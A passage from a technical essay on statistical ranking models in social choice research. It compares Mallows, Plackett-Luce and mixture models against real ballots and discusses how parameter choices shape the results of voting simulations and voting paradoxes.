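The area around antagonism is empty on both maps. Faliszewski and colleagues name three data sets that come slightly closer to it than the rest: web search results, some film ratings from Netflix, and some presidential elections of the American Psychological Association, where academics and clinicians disagreed.

Even these exceptions are weak evidence of camps. The polarization indices of the ten association elections range from 0.16 to 0.30, but a uniform electorate with five candidates scores 0.33. Its voters are on average 5 swaps from any single ranking, and 1.63 fewer from the nearer of two opposite rankings. Most of the web search elections consist of four rankings. If four rankings of many candidates are unrelated, a single representative can match only one voter exactly, while two representatives can match two, which alone gives an index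 of 0.25. The real values for these elections are between 0.23 and 0.38.

None of the models that Faliszewski and colleagues tried produced elections in one part of the map that contains many real ones, and they leave finding a model that does as an open task. Their list of nearest matches suggests that such gaps are modest. The raw ballots from Meath are 0.10 from the nearest simulated election and those from a seven-candidate election in Minneapolis are 0.12 away, both less than a tenth of the distance from identity to uniformity.

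### Do the two ranges conflict?

The best overall norm-φ in 2021, 0.70, is at the top of the range of 0.2 to 0.7 for raw ballots, and the political value of 0.75 is above it. However, the 2021 values described only the ten leading candidates, with guesses in place of missing preferences, while the raw-ballot values described the whole field, with missing preferences counted as ties. Both of the raw-ballot study's choices raise agreement and so lower norm-φ. A Mallows electorate with a norm-φ of 0.75 has an agreement index of 0.25, while the raw ballots from Dublin North and Meath, which were also in the 2021 collection, have indices of 0.41 and 0.48.

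Researchers have good reason to use a norm-φ of 0.5 to 0.8 when simulating complete rankings of about ten serious contenders. Lower values are more realistic for a long list that includes weak candidates. But a low norm-φ taken from short ballots is a poor guide to simulating complete ones. The respondents who ranked cities would be nothing like a Mallows electorate with a norm-φ of 0.31, in which most voters agree on the order of most cities.

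### How probable the real ballots are

A model can match a profile's summary and still give its ballots low probability. If two voters rank abc, two rank bca and two rank cab, the positionwise distance from uniformity is zero, so impartial culture looks like a perfect match. But impartial culture gives each ballot a probability of 1/6, while a model that allows only these three rankings, all equally likely, gives each 1/3. The six ballots together are therefore 2⁶ = 64 times as probable under the second model.

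Statisticians compare models by their log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to a set of ballots, preferably ballots that they did not use to fit the model. Adding parameters to a model never worsens its fit to the ballots used for fitting, but it can worsen the fit to new ballots.

Azari Soufiani and colleagues compared Plackett-Luce with a model whose noise is normally distributed and can have a different variance for each candidate. They used complete rankings from a survey about ten kinds of sushi and from an election with 15 candidates and 280 voters. When both models were fitted to 50 ballots, the normal model's log-likelihood on 100 other ballots was higher by 40.1 for the survey and 87.4 for the election. These gains average 0.40 and 0.87 per ballot, which makes a typical ballot about 1.5 and 2.4 times as probable as under Plackett-Luce. With only 10 ballots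 for fitting, the differences were too noisy to favour either model.

Criteria that penalise extra parameters give a less decisive result. By the BIC, the stricter of the two used, the normal model's advantage on 50 sushi ballots was 6.1 with a standard deviation of 12.6, which is indistinguishable from zero. The advantage by the AIC was 35.2, but the printed AIC figures apply only half the usual penalty for the ten additional parameters. Correcting this gives 25.2, which still favours the normal model.

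The improvement may come from the separate variances rather than the normal curve, and the experiment does not distinguish the two. A candidate with a large variance often scores above all its rivals or below all of them, so a single normal model can put it near the top in many rankings and near the bottom in many others. A single Plackett-Luce group cannot, because it gives every candidate the same noise. Sea urchin is probably such a candidate. *Uncovering the Riffled Independence Structure of Rankings* (2010) notes that many people in the survey like it and rank it high, while many others hate it and rank it low.

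### When the remaining candidates matter

The model in *Learning Rich Rankings* (Seshadri, Ragain and Ugander, 2023) still fills a ballot from the top but drops the independence assumption. Each remaining rival multiplies a candidate's strength by a factor specific to that ordered pair of candidates.

This almost completely solves the problem of the car and the two buses. Suppose the car always has strength 1. A bus has strength 1 multiplied by 19 while the car remains and by 1/38 while the other bus remains. For first place, each bus has strength 19/38 = 1/2, so half the voters choose the car. If a voter chooses a bus first, the other bus has strength 19 against the car's 1 and takes second place 95% of the time. The car therefore comes first for 50% of voters, last for 47.5% and between the buses for only 2.5%. In a Plackett-Luce model with equal strengths, it comes between them for a third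 of voters.

With ten candidates, the full model has 90 factors, compared with 9 free strengths in Plackett-Luce, though a compressed version can use as few as 20 numbers. Seshadri and colleagues tested it on ranked-choice elections, the sushi survey, NASCAR races and search engine results, and found that it gave held-out rankings significantly higher probability than Plackett-Luce or Mallows did. It predicted first places about as well as Plackett-Luce and the next few places much better. *Choosing to Rank* (2018), an earlier version of the paper, reports separate results for Dublin North, Dublin West, Meath and sushi. On all four, the smallest version of the model was slightly better than Plackett-Luce, and larger versions were significantly better.

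Mallows elections resemble political elections in how often each candidate appears at each rank, but models with one central ranking miss patterns that are visible in the ballots themselves. Using Plackett-Luce would reduce accuracy only slightly in a simulation that depends only on first choices, but could reduce it more in one that transfers votes to lower choices.

### Lower preferences in Dublin West

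Irish ballots show the same weakness below first place. Irish voters rank as many candidates as they like. *Exploring Voting Blocs within the Irish Electorate* (Gormley and Murphy, 2007) analysed the 29,988 valid votes cast in Dublin West in 2002 without filling in the preferences that voters left blank. The probability of a short ballot is the product of the probabilities of the choices the voter made, each from the candidates still available.

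They fitted Plackett-Luce and a variant by Benter, which raises every strength to a power between 0 and 1 that depends on the place on the ballot. A power of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a power of 0 makes the choice random. In either model, a candidate's strength as a share of the total is its predicted share of first places, so we can compare it with the real share:

| Candidate | Real first places | Plackett-Luce | Benter |
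|---|---|---|---|
| Lenihan | 27% | 18% | 20% |
| Higgins | 22% | 16% | 17% |
| Burton | 13% | 16% | 16% |
| Morrissey | 8% | 12% | 11% |
| McDonald | 8% | 6% | 6% |
| Bonnie | 3% | 7% | 6% |

Plackett-Luce uses one set of strengths for every place on the ballot, so the lower places reduce the leaders' estimated strengths and raise those of weaker candidates. Benter's model helps a little by raising the strengths to a different power for each place. The powers for second, third and fourth place are 0.92, 0.66 and 0.44, so odds of 4 to 1 for first place shrink to 1.8 to 1 for fourth. The powers rise to between 0.89 and 0.94 for the fifth to seventh places, possibly because only unusually committed voters rank that many candidates.

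Among the weaker candidates, only McDonald, of Sinn Féin, has a fitted strength below her share of first places. Gormley and Murphy explain that Sinn Féin supporters tend to rank their party's candidate first, while other voters tend not to rank her at all. This also counts against the 2021 method of completing ballots, since a voter who leaves McDonald out may be expressing an opinion about her.

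### Groups in a presidential election

A real electorate can contain distinct groups without being close to antagonism. Gormley and Murphy looked for such groups in eight polls from the 1997 Irish presidential campaign. They fitted Plackett-Luce and Benter mixtures with up to ten groups and chose among them by the BIC. The two September polls needed only one group, and each of the last three polls needed four. The Benter mixtures were only slightly better for two polls, so the published estimates all use Plackett-Luce.

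The last poll was an exit poll of 2,498 voters. The table gives the strengths in its four groups, as shares of the total, then the first places that the whole mixture predicts. The final row gives the official result, from Gormley and Murphy (2008), *A mixture of experts model for rank data*.

| | Weight | Banotti | McAleese | Nally | Roche | Scallon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 23% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
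| Group 2 | 27% | 0.01 | 0.83 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| Group 3 | 36% | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Group 4 | 14% | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| Mixture, first places | | 30% | 45% | 5% | 8% | 12% |
| Official result | | 29% | 45% | 5% | 7% | 14% |

The mixture comes within two percentage points of the official result for every candidate. This is a much closer match than the single-group model gave in Dublin West, but the mixture has 19 parameters and fewer candidates to fit. In the fitted electorate, two random voters disagree on the order of Banotti and McAleese with probability 0.49, of which 0.26 comes from differences between the groups.

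When Gormley and Murphy fitted a single Benter group to the exit poll, the powers fell from 0.73 for second place to 0.18 for third and 0 for fourth, as if voters had chosen their lower preferences almost at random. With four groups, Plackett-Luce does nearly as well without these powers. Much of the apparent randomness may have been disagreement between groups.

Gormley and Murphy (2008) used voters' characteristics to predict which group each voter belongs to, and found that age and satisfaction with the government mattered. This makes it less likely that the groups are an artifact of how the model was fitted.

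### How many groups?

The number of groups is much less certain than their existence. Gormley and Murphy also tried choosing the number that made held-out ballots most probable, which was almost always the largest number they had fitted. They dismissed this as overfitting, but a held-out test is designed to penalise overfitting, so the additional groups may describe real, if small, differences. Their printed BIC formula also doubles the usual penalty on each parameter, which would have favoured fewer groups if they used it in that form.

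Different analyses of the same votes can also find different numbers of groups. For a poll from 2 October 1997, the 2007 paper selects two groups, one of them an impartial-culture group with 40% of the voters. *Mixtures of Experts Models* (2018) reports three groups for what appears to be the same poll.

The psychologists' votes vary even more. *Bayesian mixture of Plackett-Luce models for partially ranked data* (2015) fits Plackett-Luce mixtures to 15,449 ballots from one of the association's elections, which had five candidates. For ballots that rank exactly two candidates, the BIC (lower is better) falls from 14,279 with one group to 13,480 with two, then rises to 13,506 with three. For all the ballots together, the best model has ten groups.

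The two-group mixture has 9 free parameters for 20 possible ballots, and the ten-group mixture has 49 for 205. But with five candidates, Plackett-Luce mixtures of three or more groups are not always identifiable, meaning that different sets of groups can give the same ballot probabilities. The ten groups may therefore predict the ballots well without corresponding to ten real types of voter among the psychologists.

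## How parameter choices change the results of voting simulations

Most voting simulations measure outcomes, such as who wins or whether a shortened ballot elects the same candidate as a full one. These outcomes can be nearly certain even when voters disagree a great deal, because a majority of many independent voters is much more reliable than any one voter.

### How many voters make a majority certain

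Under the Mallows model with φ = 0.8, 55.6% of votes put two neighbours of the central ranking in the right order and 44.4% swap them. A majority of n voters gets the pair wrong only if the share in the right order falls from the expected 55.6% to 50% or less. Hoeffding's inequality limits how often this can happen. For independent voters, the share falls short of its expected value by t or more with probability at most

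e^(−2nt²).

Here t = 0.0556, so the bound on the probability of failure is about 0.002 for 1,000 voters and 0.54 for 100 voters, which is too high to be very informative. The actual probabilities are lower. If we count a tie as a failure, the binomial distribution gives about 0.0002 for 1,000 voters and 0.15 for 100.

For any φ, t equals (1 − φ)/(2(1 + φ)), so we can work out how many voters bring the bound down to 1%:

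| φ | Votes that swap two neighbours | Voters needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 83 |
| 0.8 | 44% | 747 |
| 0.9 | 47% | 3,325 |
| 0.95 | 49% | 14,009 |

In a Mallows model with ten candidates, φ = 0.8 and 1,000 voters, the average voter disagrees with the central ranking on 16 of the 45 pairs of candidates. But the chance that the majority disagrees with it on at least one pair is at most 2%, and most of that risk comes from candidates who are adjacent in the central ranking.

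The agreement index also doesn't determine how many voters the 1% bound requires. At norm-φ = 0.5, the index is 0.5 with both 10 and 100 candidates, but the bound requires about 210 voters with 10 candidates and about 12,000 with 100.

The same φ can therefore produce a close contest or a nearly certain result, depending on the number of voters. Boehmer and colleagues' guide to election experiments classes electorates of up to 30 voters as small and those of 2,000 or more as political. At φ = 0.8, an electorate of 30 fails to put two neighbouring candidates in the right order a third of the time, while for 2,000 voters the probability of failure is at most about four in a million.

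### Cycles and paradoxes under different cultures

A Condorcet winner is a candidate who beats every other candidate in a pairwise majority vote. When a majority cycle rules out a Condorcet winner, voting rules tend to pick different winners. Cycles disappear in large Mallows electorates. Caizergues, Durand and colleagues (2025) call this limit trivial in *Probability of a Condorcet Winner for Large Electorates*.

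Under impartial culture, there is no true majority preference for additional voters to reveal. With three candidates, the chance of a cycle rises from 5.6% for three voters to 8.8% in a very large electorate. With four candidates, 17.5% of very large electorates have no Condorcet winner.

Brandt, Geist and Strobel (2016), in *Analyzing the Practical Relevance of Voting Paradoxes*, measured how parameter choices affect two voting paradoxes. The agenda contraction paradox occurs when removing losing candidates from the ballots changes who wins. The Condorcet loser paradox occurs when a rule elects a candidate who would lose to every other candidate in a head-to-head majority vote.

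The rules tested included Borda's, Copeland's and MaxiMin. Copeland's rule counts how many pairwise majorities a candidate wins. MaxiMin picks the candidate whose worst pairwise defeat is smallest.

The cultures were impartial culture, Mallows with φ = 0.8, an urn that gains ten copies of each drawn ranking, a two-dimensional spatial model, and impartial anonymous culture, which is an urn that gains one copy. The table gives their results for the agenda contraction paradox with four candidates. The middle column is calculated from the definitions of the models.

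| Culture | Pairs on which two voters disagree | Agenda contraction paradox, 1,000 voters |
|---|---|---|
| Impartial culture | 50% | slightly higher than under impartial anonymous culture |
| Impartial anonymous culture | 48% | Borda 34%, MaxiMin 16%, Copeland 8% |
| Mallows, φ = 0.8 | 49% | close to 0 |
| Urn, ten copies | 35% | 4% to 23% |

Mallows voters disagree almost as often as impartial-culture voters, but the Condorcet paradox disappears as their number grows, because the majorities become more likely to match the model's central ranking. Urn voters agree much more, yet the paradox persists. The first few draws from the urn decide which rankings become common, so each run settles on a different set of majorities, and some of those sets contain cycles.

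For MaxiMin in a large electorate, the 16% is also how often there is no Condorcet winner. If MaxiMin elects a single candidate x who is not a Condorcet winner, some rival y beats or ties x, and the result changes if everyone except x and y withdraws. If x is a Condorcet winner, no withdrawal by other candidates changes the result. Under Borda's rule, withdrawals can change the result even when a Condorcet winner exists, which helps explain its higher rate. Under the spatial model, the other rules' rates also vanished, but Borda's stayed above 20%.

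The Condorcet loser paradox was rare under every culture. It was most frequent, at 2.2%, for MaxiMin with three voters and four candidates under impartial anonymous culture, and the figure fell to 0.06% with many voters.

Brandt and colleagues chose φ = 0.8 to make paradoxes more likely, and with 50 voters this value leaves the result uncertain. With 1,000 voters, the same value leaves much less uncertainty. To make two candidates who are adjacent in the central ranking as hard to separate as they are with 50 voters, φ would have to rise to about 0.95, which is a norm-φ of 0.96 with four candidates.

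The urn setting has the opposite problem when candidates are added. Brandt and colleagues add ten copies of each drawn ranking to the urn, however many rankings it holds. With four candidates, the second voter repeats the first voter's ranking with probability 11/34, or 32%. With six candidates this falls to 1.5%, and with ten the model is practically impartial culture. Other papers avoid this by making the number of copies a fixed fraction of m!.

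Results also depend on whether the number of voters is odd or even. With six candidates under impartial anonymous culture, Copeland's rule showed agenda contraction in 44% of elections with 50 voters and 26% with 51. The rate was higher with 50 because an even number of voters allows tied majorities. *An Analysis of Random Elections with Large Numbers of Voters* (2020) avoids such ties by considering only odd numbers of voters.

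### Paradoxes in real data

Among 314 real profiles from PrefLib, Brandt and colleagues found the agenda contraction paradox in 17 (5.4%) under Borda's rule, three (1.0%) under Copeland's and one (0.3%) under MaxiMin. Plurality was the only rule that elected a Condorcet loser, which it did in 12 profiles.

They also used about 11 million elections that other researchers had built from Netflix film ratings, each with four candidates and at least 350 voters. Of these, 54,650 (0.5%) had no Condorcet winner. Agenda contraction affected MaxiMin in 18,470 of those. By the argument above, MaxiMin must have returned several tied winners in the other 36,180, so exact ties, rather than true cycles, probably explain most of the elections without a Condorcet winner.

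These rates are far below those of impartial culture and close to those of a large Mallows electorate. This is only weak evidence for the Mallows model, because any large group of independent voters will rarely produce a cycle if its majorities are not too close and the underlying shares do not themselves form one. The Netflix result mainly shows that impartial culture greatly overstates how often cycles occur in data of this kind.

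### A test with almost no disagreement

In *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule*, Berker, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) propose a method for choosing among voting rules. It splits the voters into two random groups, applies each rule to both groups, and picks the rule whose two results differ least. To check whether the most consistent rule is also the most accurate, they simulated voters with a known central ranking.

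One simulation used 50 elections drawn from a Mallows model with φ = 0.4 and 50 from a Plackett-Luce model in which each candidate was e^0.5 ≈ 1.65 times as strong as the next. Each election had 100 voters and 100 candidates.

Both settings sound moderate, since 29% of Mallows votes and 38% of Plackett-Luce votes reverse two neighbours. But most of the 4,950 pairs are far apart:

- Under Mallows, the expected-distance formula gives 65.2 reversed pairs per complete ranking, or **1.3%**. This is a norm-φ of 0.03.
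- Under Plackett-Luce, a vote reverses two candidates k places apart with probability 1/(1 + e^(k/2)). There are 100 − k such pairs, and adding up over all k gives 111.4 reversed pairs, or **2.3%**.

Voters in both models are nearly unanimous. If all 100 voters had submitted complete rankings, the majorities under the Mallows model would have reproduced the entire central ranking with a probability of about 99%, so the voting rules would rarely have given different results.

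The difficulty is that each voter ranks only ten candidates, and each candidate appears on only ten ballots. If candidates are assigned to voters at random, any particular rival appears on each of a candidate's ten ballots with probability 9/99, so the chance that two neighbours never share a ballot is (10/11)^10, or 39%. Voting rules must therefore order many neighbours without any direct comparison between them.

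The Kemeny ranking had the smallest error and the most consistent results for Mallows votes, and the ranking by fitted strengths did for Plackett-Luce votes. The experiment so far supports the method when voters nearly share one opinion and each sees a small part of the list. Berker and colleagues themselves argue that assuming one true ranking can be a mistake where people have legitimate differences of opinion, and these electorates contain hardly any such differences.

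The order of the rules was different on their real data in the same format, in which astronomers who had applied for telescope time each ranked ten proposals. The Kemeny ranking was notably less consistent than the rankings from fitted strengths or Borda's rule, but the search for it stopped after 15 minutes per split and may have missed the best ranking.

A further experiment used complete rankings of 5, 10, 15 and 20 candidates with the same parameters. It measured how often the method violated two conditions. Monotonicity requires that a winner who moves up on some ballots does not fall in the result. Union consistency requires that if two electorates lead to the same rule, the combined electorate does too. Violations generally became rarer with more candidates, but so did disagreement:

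| Candidates | norm-φ, Mallows | The same measure, Plackett-Luce |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| 15 | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| 20 | 0.13 | 0.21 |

The last column is twice the expected share of candidate pairs that a voter ranks in the opposite order to the strongest-first ranking. For these two models, the fall in violations could come from longer lists, growing agreement, or both. Berker and colleagues note one exception to the trend, monotonicity under impartial culture, where adding candidates does not make voters agree more. That fits the explanation that growing agreement causes the fall, but holding norm-φ constant would test it directly.

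### A test with a great deal of disagreement

In *Partially Informed Elections*, Stein (2023) studied what happens when officials limit how many candidates a voter may rank, as in New York City's Democratic mayoral primaries, where the limit is five. He simulated 1,000 Mallows profiles for each combination of candidate count (4 to 7), electorate size (seven sizes from 100 to 2,000) and φ (0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1). He then shortened the ballots one place at a time and recorded how often each of four voting methods still gave the same winners.

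With so few candidates, all these values of φ mean strong disagreement. At φ = 0.7, norm-φ is 0.75 with four candidates and 0.65 with seven. At φ = 0.9, it is 0.92 with four and 0.89 with seven. The lowest setting resembles the estimates for real political elections, and the others lie between those estimates and impartial culture.

One of the four methods, Schulze's, always elects the Condorcet winner if there is one. With four candidates and ballots that name only a first choice, it gave the same winners as with complete ballots this often:

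| φ | Agreement index, large electorate | 100 voters | 600 voters | 2,000 voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.25 | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.8 | 0.16 | 82% | 98% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 0.08 | 63% | 85% | 96% |
| 1 | 0 | 55% | 57% | 57% |

Adding voters makes first choices and complete ballots pick the same winner more often at every φ below 1, but has almost no effect at φ = 1. At φ = 0.9, the central ranking's top candidate gets 29.1% of first choices and the next gets 26.2%. With 2,000 voters, the second candidate ties or beats the first on first choices by chance about 4% of the time, which accounts for nearly all the mismatches at that setting. In large electorates, the experiment mostly measures how often first choices and complete ballots both pick the central ranking's top candidate.

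Stein suggests that large electorates might justify short ballots in real elections, but says this needs more research. Simulations with the Mallows model cannot provide the evidence, because under that model the candidate with the most first choices in a large electorate is always the Condorcet winner. Suppose that, under a different distribution, 40% of voters rank abc, 35% rank cba and 25% rank bac. Candidate a has the most first choices, but b beats a by 60% to 40% and c by 65% to 35%, so b wins with complete ballots. Drawing more voters from this distribution makes the mismatch more certain.

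The comparison between methods also depends on the chosen values of φ. Averaged over all settings, plurality with a runoff kept its winners 86% of the time, Schulze's and Bucklin's methods each 82%, and Coombs's 79%. With four candidates, 600 voters and one-name ballots, the four methods scored 97% or 98% at φ = 0.8, and between 48% and 63% at φ = 1. Most of the difference in the averages comes from the electorates closest to random. Including fewer of them would shrink the gaps between methods and might change their order.

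### What to report

When Boehmer and colleagues catalogued experiments for their guide, they recorded the source of the votes, the numbers of candidates and voters, and the number of profiles behind each result. Readers need a little more to judge how much the voters disagree:

- For a Mallows model, the formula, φ, and norm-φ for every number of candidates. If φ varies at random, the report should give its range and state whether the draw was uniform in φ or in norm-φ.
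- For a Plackett-Luce model, the rule that sets the strengths, with its parameters, and whether each profile gets new strengths.
- For an urn model, whether the number of added copies is fixed or proportional to m!.
- The numbers of voters and candidates, how many candidates each voter ranks, and what happens in a tie.
- The number of profiles per setting, and results for each setting as well as any average. With 1,000 profiles, a frequency near 50% has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. Brandt and colleagues drew 100,000 or more and printed 99% confidence intervals.
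- The average agreement index of the profiles that the program actually produced.

The measured index helps catch errors that aren't visible from the parameters alone. With four candidates and 1,000 voters, φ = 0.8 should give an index of about 0.16. If the software uses e^(−φd) instead of φᵈ, the same input gives 0.51. For electorates of a hundred voters or fewer, it helps to also report the average index for impartial-culture profiles of the same size, since chance alone raises the index.

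It is also useful to report how often the top candidate in the central ranking is the Condorcet winner. If the figure is close to 100%, all rules that elect Condorcet winners will almost always give the same result, so the experiment cannot distinguish between them.

This kind of description would take one sentence for the Mallows half of the experiment by Berker and colleagues. It would list the 50 profiles, φ = 0.4, norm-φ = 0.03, the 100 voters who each rank 10 of 100 candidates, and the measured agreement on the pairs that voters compared.

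## What a fitted parameter does and does not show about voters

Anyone who draws votes from a Mallows model knows φ in advance, whereas fitting estimates φ from ballots. Researchers often go further and conclude from a high fitted φ that the voters disagree a great deal.

The fitted norm-φ is the voters' average distance from their Kemeny ranking divided by half the number of candidate pairs, whatever process produced the ballots. A norm-φ of 0.8 means that voters disagree with the Kemeny ranking on 40% of the pairs on average, even if the Mallows model describes them badly.

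People usually mean more than this. They picture voters who roughly share a view and scatter around it, and they compare the scatter with that of another electorate. This picture rests on four premises:

1. The voters share one central ranking.
2. Each voter departs from it independently, and all are equally prone to do so.
3. Every swapped pair counts equally, wherever it stands in the ranking.
4. Values of φ from different data sets measure the same thing.

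### One central ranking or two

In the earlier electorate, 70% of voters rank abc and 30% rank cba, and we assume that none of them has any doubts. The Kemeny ranking is abc and the average distance from it is 0.3 × 3 = 0.9, so the fitted norm-φ is 0.9/1.5 = 0.6, which corresponds to φ = 0.497. A large Mallows group with that φ, whose voters all waver around abc, has the same agreement index, 0.4. A single group can match a 70–30 split between opposite rankings in this way for any number of candidates, but the φ it needs changes, and is 0.727 for ten candidates.

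The distances from the centre expose the difference:

| Swap distance from abc | 70–30 electorate | Fitted Mallows model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 38% |
| 1 | 0% | 38% |
| 2 | 0% | 19% |
| 3 | 30% | 5% |

Mollica and Tardella (2020), in *New algorithms and goodness-of-fit diagnostics from remarkable properties of ranking models*, credit this check to Feigin and Cohen, who in 1978 proposed grouping ballots by their distance from the fitted centre. The test statistic is the sum, over all groups, of the squared gap between the observed and expected counts divided by the expected count. With 100 voters it is about 219, and anything above 6 would count against the model at the usual 5% level. With ten candidates no test is necessary, because the fitted model predicts an average distance of 13.5 swaps with a standard deviation of 4.8, but every real voter is either 0 or 45 swaps away.

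Comparing the predicted and actual pair shares would not reveal the problem. The fitted model predicts that 67% of voters rank a above b, 67% rank b above c and 76% rank a above c. The actual share is 70% for each pair, which is within about 1.5 standard errors of each prediction with 100 voters.

The 2-Kemeny distance distinguishes the 70–30 electorate from the Mallows group. Two representative rankings match every voter in the 70–30 electorate, so the average distance falls from 0.9 to 0, while in the Mallows group it falls only to 0.57. The polarization index is 0.60 for the 70–30 electorate and 0.22 for the Mallows group. *Diversity, Agreement, and Polarization in Elections* includes a test election very close to the 70–30 case, in which 28 of 96 voters hold the reverse of everyone else's ranking. That election lies between identity and antagonism, off the path that Mallows profiles follow.

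An even split between two opposite rankings is harder to interpret, because every ranking is then an equally good centre and the fitted φ is 1, as for random ballots. The distance check therefore depends on which centre the software returns. With ten candidates, if it returns one of the two rankings that voters hold, the distances are 0 and 45. It might instead return a ranking halfway between the camps, and every voter would then be 22 or 23 swaps away, making the electorate look very homogeneous. Comparing the ballots with one another avoids the choice of centre. Under antagonism, two random voters are either 0 or 45 swaps apart, with equal probability, while under impartial culture the distance averages 22.5 with a standard deviation of 5.6.

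### Voters who copy, and voters who differ in care

Suppose ten party leaders draw rankings of three candidates from a Mallows model with φ = 0.5, and nine followers copy each leader's ballot. The expected distance from the centre is the same as for 100 independent voters, so the fitted φ is about the same on average. But only ten of the 100 ballots are independent. If the centre is known, the standard error of norm-φ is about 0.18 instead of 0.06, so a change of 0.3 between two elections could be chance.

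Copying is easier to spot when there are many candidates. With ten candidates and φ = 0.5, only about one voter in 300 submits the most common ranking, so ten identical ballots among 100 are strong evidence of coordination.

Fitting a single φ also treats all voters as equally careful. Young (1994), in *Optimal Group Decisions*, imagines a central bank's board in which two members have been right 90% of the time and three have been right 60% of the time. In a Mallows model, these rates correspond to φ values of 0.11 and 0.67. If the five members ranked three policies, a single fitted φ would be about 0.41 on average, which corresponds to a 71% success rate that none of them has. Young shows that when the board votes on two options, each member's vote should have a weight of log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the member's success rate. The better judges then get about 5.4 times the weight of the others,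 a ratio that can't be calculated from the pooled φ.

### Which pairs the voters swap

In one electorate, half the voters rank four candidates abcd and half rank them bacd. In another, half rank them abcd and half abdc. Each has an average distance of 0.5 from its Kemeny ranking, so both have a norm-φ of 0.17 and a φ of 0.16. Yet the first electorate is evenly divided over who should win, while the second is unanimous about the top two places. The fitted model predicts that 84% of voters in each electorate put the leading candidate first, but the actual share is 50% in the first and 100% in the second.

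Fitting a generalised Mallows model, which has a separate dispersion for each position, can distinguish these electorates. Counting how often each candidate takes each position also shows the difference and requires no model.

The fitted centre depends much less than φ does on this premise about how swaps count, so the premise matters less to a researcher who wants only the order of the candidates. Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah (2015), in *When Do Noisy Votes Reveal the Truth?*, consider models in which rankings become less likely the farther they are from the centre, whatever the rate of decline. Distance can be measured by swaps, by the footrule, or by the largest number of places that any candidate has moved. With enough votes, the Kemeny ranking equals the true centre under all three measures.

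### The same voters, closer candidates

Norm-φ removes the effect of the number of candidates on average agreement, but φ still depends on who the candidates are. Boehmer and colleagues give the example of athletes in a series of contests. A φ near 0 means that the athletes differ greatly in strength, and a φ near 1 means that they are so similar that even the weakest may sometimes win.

In *Better Human Computation Through Principled Voting*, Mao, Procaccia and Chen (2013) paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labour market, to sort four pictures by how many dots they contained. The pictures had 200, 200 + x, 200 + 2x and 200 + 3x dots, where x was 9, 7, 5 or 3. The smaller x was, the more mistakes there were in the rankings that voting rules produced from the workers' votes. A φ fitted to the votes would be higher at x = 3 than at x = 9, but only because the task was harder.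 Similarly, if one town has a higher norm-φ than another, its voters may be more divided, or its candidates may be more alike.

### Mistakes or tastes?

Even when all four premises hold, the same φ has two interpretations. In Condorcet's interpretation, one order of the candidates is correct, and each ballot is an imperfect judgement of it. Caragiannis and his co-authors use the Mallows model this way. In the other interpretation, people want different things and no order is correct, so φ describes how quickly preferences become rarer the further they are from the most common ranking.

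Young calls these views rationalist and relativist. In *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, Conitzer and Sandholm (2012) draw the same distinction and adopt the rationalist view, which they consider especially sensible for tasks such as selecting documents.

Both views lead to the same ranking, as in an example of Condorcet's that Young retells. Of 60 voters, 33 prefer a to b, 42 prefer b to c and 35 prefer c to a, so the majorities form a cycle. The ranking bca agrees with 42 + 35 + 27 = 104 of the 180 pairwise opinions and disagrees with 76. The next best ranking, abc, agrees with 100 and disagrees with 80. If voters judge each pair correctly with probability p > 1/2, the probability of these votes is proportional to p¹⁰⁴(1 − p)⁷⁶ when bca is the true order and p¹⁰⁰(1 − p)⁸⁰ when abc is, so bca is the better estimate of the truth. A mediator who doesn't believe there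 is a true order and wants to overrule the fewest opinions also chooses bca, because every other ranking overrules more than 76.

The views differ over how to interpret the 76 opinions. They are errors if a, b and c are policies and voters are trying to judge which one reduces crime most, but they are preferences that the group has overruled if a, b and c are films for a shared evening.

### Why ballots alone cannot settle it

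A Mallows model with three candidates and φ = 0.5 can describe two different electorates. In one, everybody is trying to report the true order abc and makes mistakes at the rate φ implies. In the other, everybody reports their own preferences perfectly, and 8 of every 21 people prefer abc, 4 acb, 4 bac, 2 bca, 2 cab and 1 cba. Each possible profile has the same probability in both, so no statistic calculated from the ballots can distinguish them, however many people vote.

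The argument doesn't depend on the Mallows formula. Mistakes could explain even the 70–30 electorate, if everyone believes abc and three voters in ten fill in the ballot upside down. That explanation is hard to believe because of what we know about how people make mistakes, which the ballots don't record.

Conitzer and Sandholm prove that if votes may depend on one another in any way, every voting rule is the best estimator of the truth under some model of mistakes. Their proof gives probability zero to every profile on which the rule would return the wrong answer. Treating ballots as evidence of a correct order therefore requires assumptions about how voters err.

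Whether we treat rankings as tastes or as judgements of a true order can change who should win. Suppose three voters rank abc and two rank bca. If these are settled tastes, a majority prefers a to each rival, and the Kemeny ranking is abc. If they are judgements of a true order, abc is still the most likely order. But Young (1988), in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting*, points out that the majority's candidate is not always the one most likely to be best, and that Borda's rule sometimes gives a better estimate. That happens here if mistakes are common. When every order is equally likely beforehand, an order's probability is proportional to φ raised to its total distance from the votes. The total distances are 4 and 9 for the two orders with a on top, and 5 and 6 for the two with b on top. At φ = 0.7, the sums are 0.280 for a and 0.286 for b, so b is slightly more likely to be the best candidate.

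Voters may also be unsure of their own tastes when there is no true order. In *Optimal Aggregation of Uncertain Preferences*, Procaccia and Shah give each voter a separate Mallows model, centred on that voter's own ranking, and look for the ranking with the smallest expected total distance from the voters' actual preferences. They prove that it depends only on each voter's probabilities of preferring one candidate to another. With φ = 0.5 for all five voters, each abc voter prefers a to b with probability 0.667. Each bca voter does so with probability 0.238, which is less than 1 − 0.667 because a and b are farther apart in bca. The expected number of voters who prefer a to b is 2.48 out of 5, so b moves ahead of a and the best ranking is bac.

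### Evidence from outside the ballots

Asking the same people to rank the candidates twice separates stable opinions from unstable ones. At φ = 0.5 with three candidates, two different voters disagree on 1.25 of the three pairs on average. One voter's two rankings should also differ on 1.25 pairs on average if φ measures random mistakes, but should be identical if it measures settled tastes. For results in between, the formula that splits disagreement into parts within and between groups gives the share due to each, with each voter treated as a separate group. If a voter's two rankings differ on 0.5 pairs on average, 40% of the disagreement is instability and 60% is lasting differences between voters.

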